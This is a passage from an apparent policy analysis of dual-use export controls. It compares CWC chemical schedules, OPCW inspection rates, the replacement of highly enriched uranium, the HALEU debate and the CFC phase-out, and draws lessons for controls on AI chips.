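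Governments have recently tried to remove the easiest substitutes by listing whole families of related chemicals. In March 2024 the UN commission that decides what to list added 16 designer precursors of stimulant drugs at once. Traffickers had apparently never used most of them, according to the European Commission's *Impact Assessment Report* (2025). China put even wider families under control that September. Since nobody sells these chemicals lawfully, the listing burdens almost no one. New substitutes had appeared after earlier listings. INCB had seen none by that November, but two months is a short time to judge by.

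The method is harder to apply to precursors with lawful customers, and governments still restrict those a few at a time. China requires permits to export certain precursors to North America. It added two chemicals to that list in September 2026, days before a meeting between Presidents Xi and Trump, bringing the total to 18, according to Associated Press' *China expands export control on drug precursors ahead of Trump-Xi meeting* (2026). Chinese companies can still sell the same chemicals to the rest of the world without these permits, and traffickers can try to buy them there.

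## Tiered rules for chemicals with large markets

The Chemical Weapons Convention covers some chemicals that almost nobody sells lawfully and others with thousands of customers. It sorts them into three lists, called schedules, and applies lighter rules to chemicals with larger lawful markets. The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) collects declarations from member governments and inspects factories.

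The OPCW's *Annex on Chemicals* bases its criteria for each schedule on both danger and lawful use. The criteria for danger include how toxic a chemical is and whether anyone has used it as a weapon. Under the criteria for use, Schedule 1 is for chemicals with little or no lawful use, Schedule 2 for those that industry does not make in large commercial quantities, and Schedule 3 for those that it may make in such quantities. UK government guidance for companies (2016) describes the schedules as "roughly based on the degree of commercial use" and relevance to chemical warfare.

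A chemical with a large lawful market can have lighter rules than a less dangerous one. Phosgene, a choking gas that armies used in the First World War, is in Schedule 3, mainly because the plastics industry uses millions of tonnes of it. Thiodiglycol, a solvent for inks and dyes, is not a weapon, but it is in the stricter Schedule 2 because it is a precursor of mustard gas.

### The three schedules

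The OPCW's *Guide to Schedules* (2018) uses mustard gas to show how the lists are related. Mustard gas is in Schedule 1, and two chemicals used to make it, thiodiglycol and thionyl chloride, are in Schedule 2 and Schedule 3 respectively.

A country may hold no more than one tonne of all Schedule 1 chemicals combined, and only for research, medicine or testing protective equipment such as gas masks. Most production must take place in a single small facility. Other approved sites may make up to 10 kg a year each, and a research or medical laboratory that makes less than 100 grams a year need not declare it. Members may trade these chemicals only with each other, and the buyer may not pass them on to a third country, according to a WTO summary of the trade rules. Both governments normally have to notify the OPCW 30 days before a shipment. The OPCW's (2025) annual report for 2024 lists only 29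 transfers of Schedule 1 chemicals in 2023.

A site must declare the Schedule 2 chemicals it makes, processes or consumes above a threshold that varies by chemical and is one tonne a year for thiodiglycol. Inspections begin at ten times that threshold, which is 10 tonnes for thiodiglycol and 10 kg for the most sensitive chemical on the list, according to the treaty text reproduced by the Federation of American Scientists. Members may not trade Schedule 2 chemicals with countries outside the Convention.

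The Schedule 3 rules on declarations and inspections apply only to producers. A site that makes more than 30 tonnes of a listed chemical a year has to declare it, and inspectors may visit if it makes more than 200 tonnes. A factory that only buys a listed chemical such as thionyl chloride, even in large amounts, does not have to declare it. Members may sell Schedule 3 chemicals to non-members if the importing government certifies what the buyer will use them for and promises not to re-export them. Seven members reported such sales in their declarations for 2023.

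A fourth category, which the OPCW calls "other chemical production facilities", covers factories that make large amounts of organic chemicals that aren't on any of the lists. These factories have to declare themselves because some could switch to making more dangerous chemicals. India's national authority for the Convention, NACWC, puts the threshold at 200 tonnes a year, or 30 tonnes for a chemical containing phosphorus, sulfur or fluorine, which are found in many chemical weapons.

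| Category | Example | Declaration begins | Inspection begins | Sales to non-members |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Schedule 1 | Mustard gas | 100 g a year in a research laboratory | Every declared site | Banned |
| Schedule 2 | Thiodiglycol | 1 tonne a year | 10 tonnes a year | Banned |
| Schedule 3 | Phosgene | 30 tonnes a year | 200 tonnes a year | Allowed with an end-use certificate |
| Other facilities | Unlisted organic chemicals | 200 tonnes a year, or 30 for some | 200 tonnes a year | No limit |

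In 2023, members reported trading about 9,300 tonnes of Schedule 2 chemicals and about 569,000 tonnes of Schedule 3 chemicals, 61 times as much. Applying the Schedule 2 rules to both would have covered far more lawful business.

### Phosgene

Phosgene is a raw material for plastics. In 2021 about 82% of it went into two chemicals used to make polyurethane foam and another 13% into polycarbonate, according to IHS Markit (2021). The foam is in sofas, mattresses and wall insulation. World output was around 2.7 million tonnes in 1989 and is probably several times that now. Even at the 1989 level, the demand ratio would be 27,000 to 1 if forbidden buyers wanted 100 tonnes a year. That is nine times the ratio for acetic anhydride.

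Mustard gas has almost no lawful market. If all 193 members of the Chemical Weapons Convention filled their one-tonne allowance with it, the world's lawful stock would be 193 tonnes, about the amount of phosgene that factories made every 40 minutes in 1989.

A company that plans to make more than 30 tonnes of phosgene in a year must tell its government in advance, according to the UK government's guidance for British firms, *Chemical Weapons Convention* (2025). The government reports to the OPCW at least 60 days before the year begins and again within 90 days after it ends. The declaration gives the site's location, the purpose of production and the quantity as a range, such as 10,000 to 100,000 tonnes. The highest range is anything above 100,000 tonnes, so a plant that made 110,000 tonnes would report the same range as one that made 400,000.

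Inspectors could not use such figures to detect that even a thousand tonnes were missing. Exact figures might not help much either, because a 1% measurement error at a plant making 100,000 tonnes a year is 1,000 tonnes.

Phosgene is safer from diversion than its ratio suggests, because very little of it is sold. Chemical Weekly (2024) reports that companies consider it too dangerous to transport in bulk, so they make it on demand and use it in the same plant. The National Academies also describe most production as captive. A thief would have to remove a lethal gas from a closed system that holds little of it at a time. Thionyl chloride has a smaller market, but producers ship it to customers in drums and tankers, so there are more opportunities to divert it under the same rules.

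### How often inspectors visit

The OPCW carried out 200 industry inspections in 2025, according to its *Opening Statement by the Director-General to the Executive Council* (2026). Dividing the number of inspectable sites at the end of 2024 by that figure gives the average interval between visits.

| Category | Declared sites | Inspectable sites | Inspections, 2025 | Average interval | Inspector-days per inspectable site, 2024 |
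|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Schedule 1 | 28 | 28 | 11 | 2.5 years | 8.2 |
| Schedule 2 | 457 | 229 | 49 | 4.7 years | 3.3 |
| Schedule 3 | 400 | 374 | 10 | 37 years | 0.26 |
| Other facilities | 4,617 | 4,441 | 130 | 34 years | 0.26 |
| All | 5,502 | 5,072 | 200 | 25 years | 0.44 |

A phosgene plant large enough to be subject to inspection therefore has about a 2.7% chance of a Schedule 3 inspection in a given year, and a 24% chance of at least one in ten years. Its chance of an inspection under either heading is somewhat different, because a plant that turns phosgene into foam ingredients usually also counts as an "other" facility. The two chances can't be added together, because the OPCW treats a site inspected under one heading as already inspected under the other when it draws the next sample.

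A plant's chance of inspection also depends on its country. The Convention limits the yearly inspections of Schedule 3 and other facilities in any one country to three plus 5% of its declared sites, with a maximum of 20. A country with 20 sites can receive four visits a year, or one for every five sites. A country with 340 sites reaches the maximum of 20, or one for every 17 sites. A country with 1,700 sites would still receive at most 20, so the average time between visits to a site would be at least 85 years. Plants in the countries with the largest chemical industries are therefore inspected least often, whatever the OPCW's budget.

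### How the OPCW chooses sites

The OPCW assesses the risk posed by each Schedule 2 site, considering the chemical and what the plant does with it. For Schedule 3, the Convention requires random selection of sites for inspection, according to the text reproduced by FAS. Software weights the draw to spread inspections fairly around the world, and can also factor in what the OPCW knows about each plant. The method for other facilities is similar.

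Under random selection, any company might be inspected, and no government can complain that inspectors have singled it out. But random selection also sends many inspectors to ordinary factories.

### What an inspection can establish

At a Schedule 2 site, inspectors check that the quantities match the declaration and that nobody has diverted the chemical to a forbidden use. At a Schedule 3 site, they check that the declaration is broadly accurate and that the plant is not making a Schedule 1 chemical. Their specific aims do not include tracing where the phosgene or thionyl chloride went. They give five days' notice and normally stay for no more than 24 hours, compared with two days' notice and up to 96 hours for Schedule 2.

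Inspectors probably have enough time to see whether a plant has the equipment and safety systems needed to make nerve agents. A company could not easily remove these in five days. Inspectors do not have enough time to audit a year's sales. They also rely mostly on records and on what they can see. They took and analysed samples at only six of the 200 sites they visited in 2024, and at none in 2021 or 2022.

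The 2024 inspections found nothing that left compliance uncertain. Eleven raised issues that needed further attention, and in 108 the inspectors recommended adding information to the declaration. Three teams arrived at factories that were listed only because of errors in the declarations. Inspections are evidently good at correcting declarations, but their ability to detect cheating is harder to judge, because they could have found none either because companies were honest or because the inspections were weak.

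Trade declarations are even less reliable. Both the exporting and the importing country report their trade in Schedule 2 and 3 chemicals, so the OPCW can compare the two. In 2023, the two countries' declarations did not match for 567 (70%) of the 807 transfers large enough to declare. Discrepancies are so common that finding one is weak evidence of diversion, and most probably have innocent causes, such as two governments recording a December shipment in different years.

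### Should the OPCW inspect large markets more?

Several governments want more inspections. The OPCW carried out 241 a year from 2015 to 2019, but the number fell to about 80 during the pandemic and has not fully recovered. In *Agenda Item 13* (2025), the Indian delegation to the OPCW urged a return to 241 in 2027. Members have approved 210 for 2026 and 241 for 2027 in a budget decision (OPCW, 2025). Inspections are due to rise by 15% between those years, while the verification budget rises by 3%, from €33.2 million to €34.2 million. In March 2026 the director-general warned that even 210 might not be feasible, because of travel costs and poor security in some countries.

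A return to 241 inspections a year would make little difference to a phosgene plant, since if they were spread over all inspectable sites, the average interval between inspections would fall only from 25 years to 21. Critics of the tiers can fairly object that this is barely supervision, and that a government wanting tonnes of a precursor would look first at the chemicals whose buyers declare nothing.

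The OPCW could inspect Schedule 3 sites more often. Matching the rate for Schedule 2 sites would take about 80 visits a year instead of 10. At the 2024 average of 9.8 inspector-days per visit, the extra visits would take roughly 690 inspector-days, or 31% of the total for all industry inspections that year. Inspecting the other facilities at the same rate would take about 950 visits a year. The long interval between Schedule 3 inspections is therefore partly a choice. It may be a sensible one, since a large phosgene plant can do little except make phosgene, while a small factory built to switch between products could more easily make a nerve agent. Because the number of inspections in each country is limited, every extra visit to a phosgene plant could mean one fewer to a factory of the second kind.

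Defenders of the light rules can also point out that the known breaches have seldom involved the factories that inspectors visit. Syria joined the Convention in 2013 but hid much of its military programme. The OPCW now thinks more than 100 places may have been involved. It visited 20 of them in the year to March 2026, when 19 of the 26 problems it had found in Syria's declarations remained unresolved. Investigators have also blamed Syrian government forces for several attacks with chlorine, which is too widely used to be on any of the schedules. In February 2026 five European governments concluded that the Russian opposition leader Alexei Navalny had been poisoned with epibatidine, a toxin that chemists once studied as a painkiller and abandoned. It is not a commercial product, and a small laboratory could make enough to kill.

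No realistic number of visits to plastics factories would have uncovered these cases. But they came to light through wars and a high-profile death, and a company that secretly sold precursors to a foreign army might leave no such evidence for years. Iraq's mustard gas in the 1980s depended on thiodiglycol bought from foreign suppliers. In 2005 a Dutch court convicted the trader Frans van Anraat of complicity in war crimes for selling Iraq more than a thousand tonnes of it. That history supports strict rules for Schedule 2 chemicals such as thiodiglycol, which are dangerous and have lawful markets small enough to monitor. It supports more frequent inspections of phosgene plants less strongly, because van Anraat was a dealer and a Schedule 3 inspection would not trace a plant's sales to dealers.

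The light rules helped make the treaty acceptable to countries with large chemical industries, and American manufacturers supported ratification. The rules are a less convincing explanation for the treaty's 193 members. The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty has almost as many members and requires much closer inspection of nuclear material, though most of its members have little or none to inspect. The ban on selling Schedule 2 chemicals to non-members also gave governments a reason to join the chemical treaty. Strict rules for phosgene would probably have kept out only a few industrial powers, but the treaty would have achieved much less without those countries.

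### What a tier needs to work

A tier works if officials can tell risky trade from ordinary trade by what the good is or how much of it someone has. For mustard gas, the chemical's identity is enough, because almost any amount outside a declared site is suspect and an inspector needs only a sample to confirm what it is. Quantity works reasonably well for thiodiglycol, since few lawful users need more than 10 tonnes a year and the OPCW can assess each one that does.

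Neither test works for phosgene. The phosgene used to make mattress foam is the same molecule as the phosgene in a shell, and the 30-tonne threshold is too high to reveal a small weapons programme. A factory could make 29 tonnes a year without declaring any of it, enough to kill a great many people. Lowering the threshold to one tonne would require more lawful producers to declare, but it would not show which of them was dangerous. The Convention also bans any use of a toxic chemical to harm people, whether or not the chemical is on a schedule, but that ban does not help anyone find a weapon.

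Ansari mentions the Convention as a possible model for a treaty on AI, and chips resemble phosgene because the same product serves lawful and forbidden users. American rules therefore rely on performance and quantity thresholds, such as the one of about 760 H100s for data centers serving Chinese companies. A buyer can get around a quantity threshold by splitting the work. Ansari cites a RAND analysis of BLOOM, a large language model trained with about 580 sextillion operations. In theory, its developers could have hidden that training as 58 separate runs of 10 sextillion each.

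Unlike chemical thresholds, chip thresholds also go out of date. A tonne of thiodiglycol makes no more mustard gas today than it did in the 1980s, but better algorithms let developers train an equally capable model with fewer chips each year. To keep covering models of the same capability, officials would have to keep lowering the threshold, and each cut would put more lawful buyers above it.

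## Replacing the controlled good in lawful use

A government can also lower the ratio of lawful to illicit demand by giving lawful buyers a substitute. Once nobody has a lawful use for a good, any shipment of it is suspect. The United States has been working to replace highly enriched uranium (HEU) in civil uses since 1978. *Reducing the Use of Highly Enriched Uranium in Civilian Research Reactors* (National Academies, 2016) argues that eliminating HEU removes the need to guard it, whereas security measures are never permanent and may fail.

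### Research reactors

A research reactor produces neutrons for experiments, not electricity. In the 1950s the United States began exporting such reactors under President Eisenhower's Atoms for Peace programme, at first with fuel below 20% enrichment. More highly enriched fuel gives more neutrons and needs replacing less often, so operators soon asked for it. By the 1970s universities in many countries were using uranium enriched to 90% or more, which can be used in a bomb. India tested a nuclear device in 1974 with plutonium from a research reactor that Canada had supplied. Four years later the US Energy Department started a programme to develop fuel that is harder to use in weapons. Its National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA) now runs the programme.

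The main difficulty was space. A fuel plate needs roughly the same amount of uranium-235 whatever the enrichment. A gram of uranium contains 0.93 grams of it at 93% enrichment but only about 0.2 grams at 19.75%, so a low-enriched plate has to hold

93 / 19.75 = 4.7

times as much uranium in the same volume. In practice it needs slightly more, because the added uranium-238 absorbs neutrons.

Fuel makers in the 1970s could fit up to about 1.7 grams of uranium into a cubic centimetre of fuel. The programme's researchers raised that to 4.8 grams with a uranium-silicon compound, which suits most research reactors and was approved by the American nuclear regulator in 1988. The most powerful reactors need uranium-molybdenum alloys, which can reach about 15 grams. Kyoto University recently converted two small experimental cores to this type of fuel. According to NNSA's *111th reactor conversion advances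 nuclear nonproliferation and innovation in partnership with Japan* (2025), the work took ten years and relied on a Korean institute to turn the alloy into powder and a French company to press and clad it.

The 1992 export law required a promise to switch to the new fuels, which gave foreign reactor operators a reason to accept them. The law also barred sales of American HEU wherever a low-enriched alternative existed. The Technical University of Munich still designed its FRM II reactor around fuel enriched to 93%, obtained the uranium from Russia, and started the reactor in 2004.

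### Medical isotopes

Molybdenum-99 decays into technetium-99m, which doctors inject into patients to image the heart, bones and other organs. Doctors use the two isotopes in almost 40 million procedures a year, according to the European Nuclear Society's *Producing LEU-based Mo-99 to reduce the use of HEU*. To make molybdenum-99, a producer puts a uranium target into a reactor and then extracts the isotope from the fission products. Half of it decays within 66 hours, so nobody can stockpile it. Before conversion, the world's producers used roughly 50 kg of HEU a year, or about two significant quantities.

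Producers persuaded Congress to relax the 1992 condition in 2005. Their best argument was the fear of a shortage. Their claim that they needed HEU was weaker, because Australia's producer had always used low-enriched targets. Congress reversed course in the American Medical Isotopes Production Act of 2012, which banned HEU exports for isotope production from January 2020, subject to a certificate that supplies were sufficient (Federal Register, 2020).

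The South African producer converted in 2017 and the Dutch one in 2018, according to Nuclear Engineering International's *Belgium's IRE moves to 100% low enriched uranium*. Belgium's Institute for Radioelements (IRE) took longer and applied for another American export licence a few months before the deadline, which Fornell (2019) called a surprise. In January 2020 the energy secretary certified that supplies were still insufficient, which postponed the ban for up to two years. The United States issued its last such licence that April, according to IPFM's *United States secures HEU-free supply of Mo-99* (2021), and the ban took effect in January 2022. IRE, the last major producer to convert, finished in March 2023. Ending this trade of a few dozen kilograms a year took thirty years from the first export law.

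### How much HEU remains, and what conversion cost

By September 2025 the American programme had converted 111 reactors and isotope plants from highly enriched uranium (HEU) or confirmed that they had shut down, according to the Department of Energy's *Defense Nuclear Nonproliferation FY 2027 Congressional Justification*. Officials once listed about 200 HEU-fuelled reactors, so a little over half are done. Many of these closed rather than changed fuel. Physics Today's *Reactor conversions need time, not more money*, published before 2018, counted only 68 reactors that had changed fuel. *Strengthen Norms Against Use of Highly Enriched Uranium* (2023), from the non-profit Nuclear Threat Initiative, counted 85 HEU facilities worldwide in 2022, down from 131 in 2007.

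The International Panel on Fissile Materials (IPFM), a group of independent experts, estimates in *The 2025 update on fissile material stocks* (2026) that countries without nuclear weapons still hold 4 tonnes of unirradiated HEU. That is at least 32 significant quantities, and about 150 if all of it is weapon-grade. IPFM's *2024 civilian plutonium and HEU declarations submitted to IAEA* (2026) reports that, among nuclear-armed states, France declares another 5.4 tonnes as civilian, including used fuel, and the United Kingdom declares 0.6 tonnes. The remaining foreign stocks are often small. Nuclear News' *NNSA removes HEU from legacy Venezuelan research reactor* (2026) reports that in 2026 NNSA removed the last 13.5 kg from a Venezuelan reactor that had been shut since the early 1990s.

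Some of the resistance to conversion has come from within the United States, where six high-performance reactors also need the densest fuels. When Physics Today wrote, the Energy Department expected to convert the last of them in 2032. In 2016, Russia, which has more HEU reactors than any other country, ended a joint study on converting them. It also supplies HEU fuel for China's new fast reactors. IPFM cites an industry source who says the second of these reactors is also using it.

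The American budget for reactor conversion and uranium supply was $143 million in fiscal 2026. The number of conversions and closures rose from 88 to 111 over roughly twelve years, or about two a year, which at the current budget comes to around $75 million each. This figure is rough, since the budget also pays for recovering uranium for industry, and host countries bear some of the costs. Assuming, as in the earlier illustration, that a nuclear explosion in a city would do $1 trillion of damage, spending $75 million on a conversion is worthwhile if it has at least a one in 13,000 chance of preventing such an explosion.

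### Why a small market helped

Four producers made most of the world's molybdenum-99. Tens of millions of patients depended on them, but no patient or hospital had to learn a new procedure when the uranium in the targets changed. A finished product can therefore have a large market even if only a handful of sites have to replace the controlled input. HEU also had few suppliers, so the United States could threaten to withhold it.

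Most research reactors belong to universities or state institutes, which run them for neutrons more than for profit and will usually accept new fuel if someone else develops it. Isotope producers were businesses, and switching to low-enriched targets required new processing equipment and created more waste for the same output. NNSA helped foreign producers pay for the change. It also supported American firms that make molybdenum-99 without HEU. Physics Today's *DOE medical isotope campaign nears completion* lists grants to these firms of $35 million, $37 million and $13 million. A government can afford such sums for a few factories, but not for every buyer of a common industrial good.

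Replacement has made little progress with the largest lawful user of HEU, the US Navy. In 2005 the United States set aside 200 tonnes of HEU it no longer needed for weapons. It reserved 160 tonnes for naval reactors and 20 for research reactors and medical isotopes, according to GAO's *Nuclear Fuel* (2026), an audit for Congress. French submarines run on low-enriched fuel, so a substitute exists, but the US Navy prefers HEU cores that last the life of the ship, and the government would have to impose the switch on itself.

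### One bomb's share of the enrichment industry

HEU has a niche civilian market, but the industry capable of making it is large. About 500 commercial power reactors are operating or under construction, and most need enriched uranium. Companies measure enrichment in separative work units (SWU), which express the effort of separating uranium-235 from uranium-238. The World Nuclear Association's *Uranium Enrichment* projected that world capacity would be about 62.9 million SWU in 2025.

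Holdren, in *On Enriched Uranium and (Iranian) Nuclear Bombs*, puts the work needed to enrich natural uranium to 93% at 202 SWU per kilogram. One significant quantity, 25 kg of uranium-235, is about 27 kg of such uranium and takes about 5,400 SWU. Its share of world capacity is

5,400 / 62,900,000 = 0.009%,

or about one part in 11,600. A single large power reactor needs 146,000 SWU a year, enough for 27 significant quantities.

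Most of the work of enriching uranium goes into the first few per cent, because that is when most of the uranium-238 is removed. For someone who starts with reactor fuel, that work is already done.

| Starting material | Share of the work already done | SWU still needed for one significant quantity | Share of world capacity for a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Natural uranium | None | 5,400 | 0.009% |
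| Power-reactor fuel, 5% | 71% | 1,560 | 0.002% |
| Advanced-reactor fuel, 19.75% | 90% | 540 | 0.0009% |
| Iran's stock, 60% | 97% | 140 | 0.0002% |

If forbidden buyers wanted ten significant quantities a year, the ratio of world enrichment capacity to illicit demand would be about 1,160 to 1. That is not far below the ratio for acetic anhydride, yet enrichment is controlled much more tightly. One reason is that power companies buy fuel rather than centrifuges. At 3 to 5% enrichment the fuel cannot explode, and the buyer has no means of enriching it further. GAO cites an estimate that four companies hold more than 99% of the world's enrichment capacity, so inspectors know where nearly all lawful enrichment happens.

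Iran shows the limits of this arrangement. Before the attacks of June 2025, it had enrichment capacity of 60,000 to 100,000 SWU a year, too little to fuel its one power reactor but enough, by Holdren's figures, for at least six simple bombs. It had also accumulated 440 kg of uranium enriched to 60%. So a plant can be negligible by the standards of the lawful industry and still be a serious danger. Lincy and Milhollin (2025), in *Iran's Nuclear Timetable*, note that no country has ever diverted material from inspected sites in a rush to build weapons, and they think a secret plant is more likely. A secret plant would not need to hide among lawful customers.

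### New reactors and richer fuel

Converted research reactors typically run on uranium enriched to 19.75%, just below the 20% threshold for HEU. Designers of small and advanced power reactors now want similar fuel by the tonne. A small core loses a larger share of its neutrons, and richer fuel compensates. The nuclear industry calls uranium enriched to between 5% and 20% high-assay low-enriched uranium, or HALEU, though some definitions start at 10%.

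*The weapons potential of high-assay low-enriched uranium* (Kemp, Lyman and colleagues, *Science*, 2024) argues that the 20% enrichment line is in the wrong place. In 1954 the US Atomic Energy Commission, drawing on studies by weapons designers at Los Alamos, concluded that uranium enriched to between 10% and 20% could be used in a bomb if someone had enough of it, and allowed exports in smaller quantities. Later American rules exempted everything below 20% from the strictest security, whatever the quantity. The exemption did little harm while the main users were research reactors, none of which held enough for a weapon.

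Kemp and colleagues estimate that several hundred to about 1,000 kg of uranium enriched to 19.75% could produce an explosion at least as large as the one at Hiroshima. The US government is funding more than ten reactor designs whose cores would contain from several hundred to many thousands of kilograms. Kemp and colleagues recommend either keeping power-reactor fuel below 10 to 12% enrichment or guarding significant amounts of more enriched fuel as closely as highly enriched uranium. They also want US weapons laboratories to review the question and outside experts to check the result.

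The American Nuclear Society (2024) replied that research reactors had used HALEU for over 60 years with no evidence of attempted diversion. It also argued that building a bomb from such fuel would be extremely difficult, and that the United States should not redefine weapons-usable uranium on its own. The last point is sensible, but the 60-year record does not refute the article. Research reactors were safe partly because they held too little HALEU to be worth stealing, and a power reactor with several tonnes would lack that protection.

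*On the practicalities of producing a nuclear weapon using high-assay low-enriched uranium* (Cosgrove and Read, 2024) raises a better objection, that a lower limit would have real drawbacks for reactor design, which Kemp and colleagues barely discuss. The danger also depends on the form of the fuel. Some reactors would use tennis-ball-sized pebbles filled with coated grains of uranium. According to *Reducing Proliferation Risks with High-Assay Low-Enriched Uranium Fuels*, a thief would need about 150,000 of them to have even a theoretical chance of making one weapon. That is two years' supply for such a reactor and would be hard to remove unnoticed. A government that owned the reactor could take the pebbles more easily, and could also enrich the uranium further, with a tenth of the enrichment work left to do.

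Jill Hruby, then head of NNSA, answered for the government in *NNSA Administrator Jill Hruby Issues Statement on Understanding and Assessing the Risks* (2025). She wrote that the agency had regularly evaluated HALEU, mostly in classified reports, and was finalising plans for a study by the National Academies. Meanwhile, GAO reports that the government has awarded two companies $1.8 billion to build HALEU production capacity.

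Forecasts of demand vary widely. The Energy Department estimated in 2024 that American companies would need 50 tonnes of HALEU a year by 2035 and about 500 by 2050. At 1,000 kg per weapon, 500 tonnes would be enough for 500 weapons. In scenarios from the Breakthrough Institute, which favours nuclear power, American HALEU production would take between 36 million and 71 million SWU a year by 2050, Power Magazine reports. Even the lower figure is more than half of today's world capacity. But many of the reactors may never be built. According to a 2021 industry survey, developers would need 700 tonnes in total by 2030, but the department now expects to have supplied about 23 tonnes by then.

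Some of that supply comes from NNSA's nonproliferation office, which is responsible for removing HEU and dilutes surplus HEU to make fuel for advanced reactors. In March 2026 the office shipped 1.7 tonnes of HALEU from a closed Japanese research facility to the United States for the same purpose, its largest international uranium shipment, according to NNSA's *DNN Sentinel* (2026). Diluting HEU reduces the danger from that material, but if the reactors succeed, it will also have helped create a large lawful market for HALEU, which is closer to weapons-grade than ordinary reactor fuel is.

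Plutonium policy has changed more abruptly. In May 2025 the United States stopped its programme to dilute and bury surplus plutonium, and the Energy Department has since identified 19.7 tonnes, about 2,500 significant quantities, that private companies could use as reactor fuel. The decision creates lawful demand for plutonium, which the government had been trying to avoid. The American Nuclear Society supports the change, arguing that the material is more valuable as fuel than as waste. The world's declared civil stock reached 379 tonnes at the end of 2024, 5 tonnes more than a year earlier, and only 146 tonnes of it are under international safeguards. Companies that process plutonium in bulk would also face the measurement errors that already make the material hard to account for at large plants.

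### Chlorofluorocarbons

Replacement has also worked in a very large market. In the late 1980s the world made about a million tonnes of chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) a year, which were used to cool refrigerators and cars, make foam and clean circuit boards. CFCs destroy the ozone layer, which shields the Earth from ultraviolet light. Under the Montreal Protocol of 1987 and its later amendments, rich countries agreed to stop making them by 1996, with small exceptions, and developing countries by 2010.

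Users of CFCs needed a compound that would boil at the right temperature or dissolve grease, not the chlorine that damaged the ozone layer, and chemists found other compounds for most purposes. Some electronics factories switched to cleaning with soap and water. DuPont, the largest producer, earned only about 2% of its revenue from CFCs and expected to sell the replacements. The Montreal Protocol restricted trade with countries that did not join, and its rich members set up a fund that has paid developing countries more than $4 billion to help them switch.

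But a ban makes every remaining buyer an unlawful one. In 1995 tens of millions of American cars still had air conditioners designed for CFC-12, and converting one could cost a few hundred dollars. A federal tax of $5.35 a pound added about $160 to the price of a 30-pound cylinder, while factories in Russia, China and India could still produce the chemical cheaply. Smugglers often labelled new CFCs as recycled because importers could lawfully buy recycled ones. Estimates of world smuggling in the mid-1990s range from about 16,000 to 38,000 tonnes a year, or 2 to 4% of the market before the ban. Smuggling declined as the old cars wore out and the factories closed.

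A second breach came after the worldwide ban. In 2018 Stephen Montzka and colleagues reported in *Nature* that emissions of CFC-11 had risen by about 13,000 tonnes a year, or 25%, after 2012, even though members of the treaty were reporting almost no production. The Environmental Investigation Agency, a campaign group, then found 18 Chinese companies that admitted using CFC-11 to make insulating foam because it was cheaper and worked better than the alternatives. In 2019 Matthew Rigby and colleagues used measurements from South Korea and Japan to trace 40 to 60% of the global increase to eastern China. The Chinese government cracked down, and by 2019 world emissions had returned to about their level before the rise.

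This discovery was possible because there was no lawful production. If factories had still been making hundreds of thousands of tonnes for permitted uses, an extra 13,000 tonnes in the air would have looked like ordinary leakage. Even so, scientists took about five years to report the increase. They also had an advantage that nuclear inspectors lack, because a CFC made anywhere eventually mixes into air that anyone can sample.

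The world replaced CFCs faster than civil HEU, although the CFC market was much larger. The worldwide ban on CFCs came 23 years after the signing of the Montreal Protocol, and almost all production stopped. The programme to replace HEU is 48 years old and a little over half finished. The small HEU market made the programme affordable, but no treaty bans civil HEU or sets a date for ending its use. The CFC rules applied to everyone and penalised countries that refused to join. The CFC ban could also succeed despite some cheating, because the ozone layer can recover while smugglers supply 3% of the old market. By contrast, 3% of a few tonnes of HEU could be enough for a bomb.

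### Is there a substitute for AI chips?

Reactor operators could get neutrons, and refrigerator makers could get cooling, without the property that made the old product dangerous. But AI developers and forbidden buyers both want chips that do a great deal of arithmetic quickly. A slower chip like Nvidia's H20 might be safer to sell to China, but lawful customers elsewhere would not accept it in place of the best chips. If a substitute raised the cost of Nvidia's data-center products by 1%, its customers would pay an extra $4.3 billion a year at current sales, which is 30 times the American budget for reactor conversion and uranium supply.

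Nvidia has tried to separate two groups of buyers before. In 2021, cryptocurrency miners were buying so many of its gaming cards that gamers could not find them. Nvidia programmed new cards to mine the currency Ethereum at about half speed while running games normally. Within weeks it accidentally released software that removed the limit from the first model, and by May 2022 miners had software that unlocked most of the others. The restriction lasted little more than a year, even though mining and gaming were easier to tell apart than lawful and unlawful AI training.

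Chips that can run trained models but not train new ones would be closer to low-enriched uranium, since many lawful customers only want to run models. The distinction between running and training is less useful than it was, because developers now train models partly by having them attempt many problems and rewarding the successes. Chips that only run models can therefore do much of the computation for training. A forbidden buyer with a stolen or published model could also do harm by running many copies of it.

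For AI chips, the closest parallel may be renting. Russia supplies the fuel for Iran's power reactor and takes it back after use, so Iran gets electricity without keeping the fuel. A cloud company likewise sells computing power and keeps the chips. If more lawful customers rented, fewer companies would need to own advanced chips and inspectors would have fewer sites to visit. But someone would still have to check what the renters are doing, because rented computing power can be misused, whereas electricity can't be made into a bomb.

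In 2024, Gabriel Kulp and colleagues at the RAND Corporation proposed a more direct substitute, chips that communicate at high speed only with a small, fixed set of others. A university or hospital could use a few dozen of them normally, but a smuggler could not easily combine thousands to train a large model. Big cloud companies need large clusters and would keep buying ordinary chips. If they account for 80% of lawful purchases, as in the earlier example, the restricted chips would only have to suit the other 20%, the buyers officials find hardest to watch. The restriction would have to survive determined tampering, and developers are getting better at training over slow connections, which could weaken it. If it did work, the restricted chips could spread faster than new reactor fuel has, because data centers replace their chips every few years, while some research reactors have run for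 half a century.

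## How excluded buyers create rival suppliers

Buyers excluded by a control also look for substitutes. If they have ordinary civilian needs and money to spend, another company can build a business supplying them. That company gains scale and experience, and may later win customers from the original sellers. The control then loses its effect, because the excluded buyers no longer need the original sellers.

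### When a rival can pay its way

Suppose it costs $10 billion to design an AI chip and prepare to manufacture it, and each chip sells for $5,000 more than it costs to make. If excluded buyers want 100,000 chips a year, a new chipmaker selling to them needs 20 years to recover its investment. If they want 2 million a year, it needs one year. A rival therefore becomes more likely as illicit demand grows, which for a given lawful market means as the demand ratio falls. A ban on all Chinese buyers offers a new chipmaker one of the largest markets in the world, while a ban on only Chinese military users would leave it very few customers.

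Costs also fall with experience. The cost per unit of manufactured goods typically drops by 20% each time total output doubles, and at that rate five doublings cut it by two thirds. Rittenhouse (1994), in *Control of Dual-Use Technologies*, argued that makers of electronics and computers must spread their development costs across a worldwide civilian market, and that officials could not slow the technology's spread. His point about scale is sound, although he was an executive at General Electric, which had an interest in lighter export rules.

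Besides customers, a rival supplier needs to know how to make the good and be able to get the machines and materials. Lewis's *H200* catalogues export controls that he thinks backfired, but he acknowledges a few successes, such as controls on designs for military jet engine parts. He attributes these successes to controlling the know-how as much as the finished engine.

### Performance limits on computers

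In the 1990s the United States limited computer exports by speed, measured in millions of theoretical operations per second (MTOPS). It raised the limits five times in six years for a group of about 50 countries that included China, Russia and India.

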